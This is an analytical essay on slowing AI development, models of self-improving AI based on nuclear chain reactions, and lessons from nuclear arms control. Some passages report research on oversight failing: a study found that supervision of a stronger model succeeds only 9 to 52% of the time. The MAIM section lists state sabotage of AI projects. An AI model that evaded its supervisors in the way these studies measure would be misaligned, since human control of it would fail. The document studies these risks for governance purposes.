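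These decisions refute the claim that competition prevents a leading company from stopping even for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that anyone could stop for years. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replies that a false claim made so publicly would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

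Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and, in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is close to half of the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in December. A company that made no progress for that long could lose much of its lead, but Anthropic's research continued.

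That is the main reason some forecasters think the delay achieves so little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Waiting periods postpone them for longer because they slow the use of each new model to build the next, but the estimates assume that the waiting periods stay in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

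| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that such medians come from very wide distributions, so the exact number of days deserves little weight. The direction still seems right, because a company that postpones one stage of its work while its researchers continue the rest will lose much less than six weeks of progress.

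A short delay can still be worthwhile. If waiting in the two-period example cost only 1 in lost earnings instead of 10, it would be better than releasing now as long as it exposed more than 9% of harmful systems, rather than more than 90%. Six weeks spent protecting the weights could pass that test even if they delayed dangerous capabilities by only a few days. They would do much less about Lifland's main concern, that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe with high confidence. Lifland expects solving this to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so thinks it would probably require an international agreement.

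## Nuclear chain reactions as a model of self-improving AI

The time a slowdown gains depends partly on how strongly each advance in AI speeds up the next. People who expect a strong effect often use the nuclear chain reaction as a model. In a chain reaction, a small change in one number determines whether the process dies out or grows until something stops it.

### Rutherford, Szilard and expert denial

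On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association about splitting atoms. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), he called it "moonshine" to hope that this would release nature's "mighty energy". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London. Soon afterwards he realised that if an element split when hit by one neutron and released two, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934, though he did not know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

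Doubts about a chain reaction lasted almost until that reactor was built. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to a 2025 book warning about superintelligence, recounts that Enrico Fermi, who later led the reactor's construction, responded to the idea with "Nuts!" Asked what he meant, he said it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, which his colleague Isidor Rabi did not consider remote.

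Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists were firing charged particles at atoms, and nearly all the particles lost their energy before reaching a nucleus. But he was wrong to add that nobody was ever likely to do better. The episode shows that a leading expert's denial can be proved wrong within a few years, when someone finds a mechanism the expert had not considered.

Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic power does not show that any particular denial is wrong. Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, and the physicists he approached were unenthusiastic. They were right, because beryllium cannot sustain a chain reaction and had looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. Most physicists were also right to reject the 1989 announcement of nuclear fusion at room temperature. People seldom retell such stories, or stories of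 alarms that came to nothing, so Rutherford's error is a poor guide to how often experts are mistaken. Someone who cites it against a sceptic about superintelligence still has to find the fault in the sceptic's reasoning.

### The multiplication factor

The number that matters in a chain reaction is the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new events that each event causes. One event leads to k events in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and kⁿ after n generations. After ten generations,

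1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

At k = 0.9 the reaction fades, and the total number of events has a ceiling however long it runs:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

At k = 1.1 the total passes 10 in the seventh generation and keeps growing until the fuel runs low or the material blows apart. The ceiling on the total rises steeply as k approaches 1, from 100 at k = 0.99 to about 1,667 at k = 0.9994. At k = 1 there is no ceiling.

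For neutrons, k depends on the materials and on the size of the pile, because neutrons escape through the surface. Fermi's group built small test piles and used them to estimate k for a very large one. In 1941 the estimate was 0.87, so no pile of those materials would sustain a reaction. Better designs and purer materials raised it, and in August 1942 it passed 1 for the first time, reaching 1.04, according to *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008). The group then knew that a reactor was possible and could calculate how big to make it.

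### The first reactor and its delayed neutrons

The reactor was a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a disused football ground at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that it would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, he had the last neutron-absorbing control rod pulled out a little at a time. In the morning k was still below 1, so he told his colleagues that the pen recording the neutrons would rise to a certain point "and level off". *Assembly for the Test* describes him marking the point on the graph and the pen stopping there. In the afternoon the pen kept climbing, as he had announced it would.

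The official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives the reactor's k as about 1.0006 with all the absorbers out. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. Most neutrons leave a splitting nucleus almost at once, and in a graphite pile the next generation follows about a thousandth of a second later. If all neutrons behaved like that, the reaction would have doubled roughly every second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from fragments that decay seconds to a minute later. These delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation to nearly a tenth of a second, so the reaction took around two minutes to double, and the operators had plenty of time to push a rod back in.

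The benefit can be much larger than this. *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* (2021) gives an example in which a reactor's power would rise about 20,000-fold in one second without delayed neutrons, but only slightly with them.

This protection ends if k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, because the prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction on their own. The Chicago reactor's excess of 0.0006 was less than a tenth of the delayed share. A bomb's excess has to be greater than that share, and *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) notes that prompt neutrons alone account for k in a bomb.

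Physicists at Los Alamos tested the fast reaction in early 1945, before they had a bomb. *Critical Assemblies* (Kimpland, Grove and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, which Otto Frisch designed and Richard Feynman compared to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon. Frisch's group dropped a slug of uranium hydride through a hole in a larger block of it. For about a hundredth of a second, the slug and block together could sustain a reaction on prompt neutrons, and the reaction stopped when the slug fell out the other side. The bursts matched the theory very well. Two of the experimenters, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, later died after accidents with other assemblies, Daghlian's when a block slipped and Slotin's when a screwdriver did. They knew the physics as well as anyone, but they were adjusting k by hand, with nothing to stop the reaction if they made a mistake.

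### From neutrons to ideas

Turing (1950) applied the chain-reaction analogy to machines long before anyone could build a capable one. He compared a mind to an atomic pile and an idea to a neutron entering it from outside. He suggested that most minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but he said the comparison was not a convincing argument.

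The mathematician Irving John Good, Turing's wartime colleague, argued that intelligent machines could design even more intelligent ones. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes a 1959 version of the argument, but the famous version came six years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, which is close to what people now call a superintelligence. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

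Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." That is good advice if it means testing an idea that a story suggests, and Good's argument doesn't depend on any story. But he was wrong about the timing, as he thought somebody would probably build the machine in the twentieth century.

Good's premises establish only that each machine can design a better one, which does not guarantee the explosion he said would "unquestionably" happen. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor adds 5 points, and the next adds 2.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink in this way. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated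 this requirement as a separate premise, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, built on Chalmers's analysis and distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but not better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, used the Chicago reactor as an example in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he points out that a regular, repeating process can still change its behaviour sharply. Adding one more layer of bricks or withdrawing another foot of control rod can raise k from 0.9994 to 1.0006. Yudkowsky writes that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much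 like 56.

Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact, mainly because each improvement to an AI has to be a new discovery. A neutron splits one uranium nucleus much as it splits another, but nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He still thinks that someone looking at a self-improving AI from far enough away could ask what its average multiplication factor was.

A commenter on the essay objected that the story could just as well support Hanson, since Fermi had a well-tested theory and used it to make a definite prediction. Another replied that Hanson's theory was nothing like Fermi's, because it rested on a rough line through a few historical events, but conceded that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. Both commenters seem right. Fermi could predict the crossing because he had measured how neutrons behave in graphite and uranium, and neither side in the debate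 had comparable measurements for AI.

A nuclear chain reaction also goes through generations much faster than AI development does. The gap between a k of 0.9994 and 1.0006 matters in uranium because many generations pass within a few minutes. After only ten generations, one neutron would have become, on average, 0.994 neutrons at the lower value and 1.006 at the higher. If a generation of AI models takes six months, ten generations take five years, and nobody would notice by then whether k was slightly above or below 1.

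### A growth equation for capability

Most recent models of self-improving AI replace k with an equation for the growth of capability, A:

rate of growth of A = c × Aᵖ

Here c is a constant and p describes how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, so A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen, so the equation must stop being true by then.

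Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before. The table shows the consequences if the first doubling takes one year.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 14 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
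| 2 | half | 2 years |

The reactor analogy is misleading here in two ways. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, whereas capability with p below 1 keeps growing, only more slowly than an exponential. Capability growth also doesn't change abruptly as p passes 1. Raising p from 0.9 to 1.1 shortens the time from 14 years to 7.5, which matters a great deal for policy but is unlike the difference between a cold reactor and a runaway one.

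The philosopher Toby Ord sets out where p might come from in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose that A is the efficiency with which AI systems turn computing power into research. Doubling A then doubles the amount of AI research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. Twice the labour brings less than twice the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and an exponent λ (at most 1) measures how much of the benefit survives. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a second number, β, measures how quickly. Together these give

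p = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p is 1.1. If ideas became a little harder to find and β rose to 0.7, p would fall to 0.9.

### Delay in the loop

Ord mainly criticizes such equations for treating improvement as continuous, when in practice somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. He calls the time this takes the generation time, a term he borrows from chain reactions, epidemics and population growth. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, the curve cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain in each generation.

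An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) shows why the generation time matters. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and they run on those computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many are complete within four years. But if making a new chip always takes at least three months, the doublings settle to one every three months, which is still extremely fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

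Ord thinks something like this is quite plausible for AI as a whole. Progress would speed up as machines took over from people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally slow as the systems approached some limit. He does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

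The reactor comparison is more useful here than it was for thresholds. Delayed neutrons made the reactor controllable by lengthening the average time between generations, and long training runs, slow experiments and chip factories similarly lengthen the time between generations of AI. The waiting periods that Amodei proposes would deliberately add to this delay. But reactor operators can't switch off delayed neutrons, whereas AI companies have strong reasons to shorten their training runs to get ahead of rivals, and they can abandon a waiting period. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly the delay was shrinking.

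Measuring p is harder, because its value depends on the scale used for intelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For instance, chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Their p is 0 when measured by Elo rating and 1 when measured by odds. Physicists don't have this problem with k, because they all count neutrons the same way.

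### Estimates for AI research

The closest thing to a measurement of k for AI is the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Humans did nearly all of the research behind this progress.

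*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, looked for the sources of that progress, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature contributed less than another tenfold. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with computing power. Part of the apparently steady flow of ideas was therefore a result of bigger computers. If computing power stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, even with many more researchers.

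In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to study whether labour can make up for a shortage of chips. In one version of their model, researchers and computing power could easily replace each other, so adding many AI researchers would speed up progress even with the same chips. In the other, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models, they could hardly replace each other. The data did not settle which version was right, so it remains unknown how easily researchers can replace computing power, which is one of the quantities that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

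AI's share of AI research is also hard to measure. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said that they used its model Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. But in a trial earlier that year by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, while believing it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved too much since then for either result to be a guide to their present effect, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity.

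Even when AI does a large share of the work, the remaining tasks also limit how much research speeds up. If AI halves the time that 60% of the work takes, the whole job goes only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes only ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come only when AI took over the last few tasks.

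Forecasters disagree about what would happen then. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), put the ratio of λ to β at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The ratio must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without more chips. They estimate about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Ege Erdil, in *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025), doubts that software progress could accelerate in this way, because new ideas in AI have come along with more computing power and researchers need computing power to test them. Much of Davidson and Houlden's range lies below 1, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

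*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the simpler sceptical argument that sixty years of effort have produced no intelligence explosion. This counts against Good's timetable but is weaker evidence about the future, because for most of those years people did all the research and there was no loop to observe. By August 2026, Ord could list cases of AI helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion will follow, since p may change later. Fermi could predict from his test piles what a bigger pile of the same materials would do, but a more capable AI system is not just more of the same material.

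### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project also had to consider whether a runaway process could kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a small group of physicists in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen, but the physicists kept checking.

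Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first bombs exploded. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen could produce with the energy that hot air loses as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out, just as a chain reaction does when k is below 1. Nobody had measured the fusion rate, so they assumed one about as high as physics allowed. Even then the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, although at the most dangerous temperature they were only about 1.6 times as large. They added that the bombs then under consideration could not heat enough air to such temperatures. But they acknowledged that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended more work.

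The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work in Chicago, had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account, saying that there had never been any such probability because the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. The surviving report supports Bethe, since it compares energies and gives no probability.

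A calculation can also be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a calculation gives a tiny risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than its result. Suppose an argument rules out a catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then 10 in a million, more than three times Compton's reported limit.

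In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to make a comparable calculation before releasing a superintelligence. He wanted them to work out the "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of it, rather than rely on feeling good about their systems. His own estimate, above 90%, drew on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They had language models play four games in which one model tried to supervise or catch out another, then modelled how well supervision would work as the gap in ability grew. When the supervised model was 400 Elo points stronger, enough to win ten games for each loss, supervision succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game.

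These measurements are useful, but they are not equivalent to Konopinski's calculation. His group could assume the worst about nitrogen because physics limits how fast nuclei can fuse and sets a minimum on how much heat the air must lose. No accepted theory sets similar limits on a superintelligence's abilities or goals. Tegmark's figure depends on how far ahead the stronger system is, whether supervising it resembles one of the four games, and whether developers would rely on that kind of supervision alone. Changing any of these assumptions could greatly raise or lower the figure.

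Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued, in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), that all such numbers lack a foundation. There is no reference class of past extinctions by AI, no theory for deducing the probability, and no evidence that people who give subjective estimates are good at this kind of forecast. A company could also choose assumptions that gave the number it wanted.

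Tegmark's demand is still reasonable despite these objections if its purpose is to make companies show their reasoning. A company that had to publish a figure would have to state its assumptions, and outsiders could attack them, as Bethe attacked Teller's. If no defensible figure exists, a company that wants to go ahead is in an awkward position, because the physicists of 1942 kept calculating despite their ignorance of nitrogen. The lack of a figure would not mean that the risk is high. Teller's fear was reasonable when he raised it, and further work showed it to be groundless.

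## The history of nuclear control as a guide to AI

People who advise governments on AI are usually more interested in the politics of the nuclear bomb than in its physics, such as chain reactions. They want to know who tried to keep the bomb secret, who tried to put it under international control, and why most countries never built one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear control. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then checked reference lists for further studies. Each of the 43 studies is mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draws explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz excluded work that mentioned the comparison without examining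 a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular AI weapons.

The studies fall into four problem areas: early attempts to govern a transformative technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers lessons from policies that failed, and widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because statesmen once took equally radical ones seriously. The selection of studies somewhat favours this conclusion, since a study that found nothing to learn from nuclear history would rarely have qualified.

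### Secrecy and espionage

Szilard is the usual example of a scientist who saw a danger early and acted on it. He handed his 1934 patent on the chain reaction to the British Navy, apparently to keep it secret. In research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, Katja Grace investigated how much he achieved. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the armed forces in it.

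Szilard's later campaign for secrecy had more effect. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before 1939. Within about a week of the news that uranium could split, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had all thought of it. With difficulty, Szilard kept Fermi quiet. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and on 22 April 1939 it published a measurement showing that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject and set up a project. Grace concluded that the French paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes.

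Szilard kept trying, and persuaded Fermi to withhold his results on graphite, a possible material for reactors. But Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* dates fairly complete self-censorship to more than a year after the first attempt. Likewise, AI researchers who want to hold back a dangerous method need everyone who could publish it to agree before some public result makes the method obvious.

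The secrecy may not have changed the outcome. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes the popular account, in which the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly, nobody corrected him because Fermi's results stayed secret, and Germany turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Bothe's graphite was unsuitable because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi considered, so giving it up was a sensible decision in wartime. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

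Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent American scientists disappeared from the journals. In 1945 the US government deleted a sentence about a reactor problem from the second version of a public report, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions learned that the problem was important.

The guards and censors at Los Alamos did not keep out Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British mission, passed on detailed documents about the implosion bomb, and the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass also spied for the Soviets. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that the latest batch of papers he had received was about 3,000 pages long. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building the bomb.

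Ord estimates that key nuclear ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He uses this estimate to argue against making AI more powerful first and working on safety just before it reaches human level. Even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, he argues, rivals would by then be so close behind that there would be almost no time left for safety, so safety research has to go on alongside the work to make AI more powerful.

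Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and it could recruit from a generation of committed communists, many of whom were disgusted by offers of money. He calls his view that spying will remain very effective a guess. But his conclusion is stronger for AI, because someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product. Fuchs delivered his most detailed account of the bomb in October 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* likens such a theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* judges that protecting weights from foreign states would take a level of security nobody has ever seen.

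### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States conditionally offered to give up the bomb. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Oppenheimer did much to shape. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

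Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan for nuclear control to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report it was based on had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, but Baruch wanted swift penalties that no country could veto. The United States would also keep its bombs until the system was working, so Soviet leaders would have had to admit inspectors in return for a promise. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, this is why they demanded a rewrite. The talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949 made them pointless.

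*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the years from 1944 to 1951 and concludes that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics eroded it. A 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, notes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan for nuclear control as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It concludes that a proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI will not look fair to its rivals.

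But this is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, and other explanations fit it too. Stalin expanded his bomb programme straight after Hiroshima and might have rejected even a fair plan. If so, an AI agreement that avoided Baruch's mistakes could still fail. The United States also had a monopoly to trade away in 1946, whereas American AI companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so it now has a smaller lead to lock in and less to offer.

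### The atomic agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, has much weaker powers than Baruch's authority would have had. It owns no uranium mines. Its inspectors weigh, sample, seal and film nuclear material to check that it is where governments say it is. This works because plutonium has mass and nobody can copy it. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and if that much is missing from a store, the accounts will not balance.

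*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most of the studies in Hatz's review that consider the idea stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI changes faster than international bodies do, and private companies do most of the work. The IAEA has also had trouble with enforcement because it relies on governments to act on its warnings. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, although the agency had reported its violations to the UN Security Council. Baker's 2023 study, one of the 43 in the review, reaches a more optimistic conclusion, arguing that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the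 methods in advance.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but in 2025 nine countries had it.

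Nobody knows how much of that success is due to the treaty. Some countries relied on American protection and might never have built a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues think it became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI because it suggests the United States and China would agree only after each had built something capable of devastating the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless propose an "NPT+" for AI, in which a limited number of states would have the most advanced systems, accept norms on their use and share the benefits. Hatz notes that such arrangements can divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that do not, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear treaty as well.

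### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Fear of retaliation can restrain rival states where treaties do not. In nuclear deterrence, two countries each have weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither attacks because it expects devastating retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes this condition, called mutual assured destruction, as a limit on great-power conflict since the late 1950s.

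*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a counterpart to mutual assured destruction called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The argument has five steps.

1. A state starts a project to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whether the project goes well or badly. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate them.
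3. The rivals have ways to disable the project. They can spy on it, secretly corrupt the training, openly attack the cooling or power supply with hackers, and as a last resort bomb the data centre.
4. The state cannot protect the project well enough. Putting a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders could still sabotage it.
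5. Because the state expects sabotage, it gives up the attempt, or it lets rivals inspect its data centres to see that they are doing ordinary work.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, without needing a treaty. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it would give the powers time to negotiate inspections.

The threat is weaker than the nuclear one, however. A nuclear attacker fears the destruction of its own country, while a state building superintelligence mainly fears that the project will fail. Suppose that finishing first is worth ten times what the project costs, and that sabotage loses the state only the money it has spent. If q is the chance of sabotage, going ahead is worth, on average,

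10 × (1 − q) − 1,

in units of the project's cost. This is positive unless q is more than 90%. If sabotage came with further damage worth ten times the cost, a q above 45% would be enough to deter the state. If the damage were worth 1,000 times the cost, as it might be in a nuclear war, a q of about 1% would do. The figures are invented, but they show why nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is quite uncertain, while MAIM needs rivals to be very good at sabotage or willing to threaten much more than a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues do include threats to other assets among the options, although that brings the danger of a wider war.

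| Condition for deterrence | Nuclear weapons | MAIM | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side is vulnerable | No defence can stop a large missile attack | Large data centres cannot withstand missiles or determined hackers | Yes, while training needs large, visible sites |
| Cautious governments make the decisions | Few governments have the bomb | Few governments could run or sabotage a leading project | Partly, because companies also make decisions |
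| The forbidden act is easy to recognise | Satellites and radar can detect a launch | Spies must judge how close a research project is to success | Disputed |
| The threat lasts | Submarines survive a first strike | Sabotage might stop working once a rival has superintelligence | Disputed |

The most serious difficulty is probably recognising the forbidden act. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls how the United States learned of the first Soviet test in 1949. Weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles, and some senior officials still refused to believe the result. Superintelligence would leave no such particles. Washington's surprise at the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that governments can misjudge a rival's position even when the rival publishes its models.

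Timing makes this worse. A country with nuclear submarines can wait because they would survive an attack, but one that relies on sabotage may lose its chance if it waits, so it has a reason to strike early and on doubtful evidence. To guard against this, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals tell each other in advance which actions would bring which responses, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it was training a forbidden model, without revealing any secrets.

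AI may also weaken nuclear deterrence. In an interview with Rodriguez, the researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy consider whether AI could help a state cut an enemy's links with its nuclear forces or build missile defences good enough to block retaliation. Better sensors might also find submarines. The Modern War Institute article argues that AI is likely to help those who hide weapons as well as those who look for them, so any such advantage would probably not last long.

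### The two technologies, property by property

A nuclear policy can fail for AI because of a single difference between the two technologies, if the policy depends on the feature that differs. The table lists the main differences and the policies each one affects.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Policy affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material or software | Each bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium | A model is a file that runs on chips | Inspectors can keep accounts of chips but not of models |
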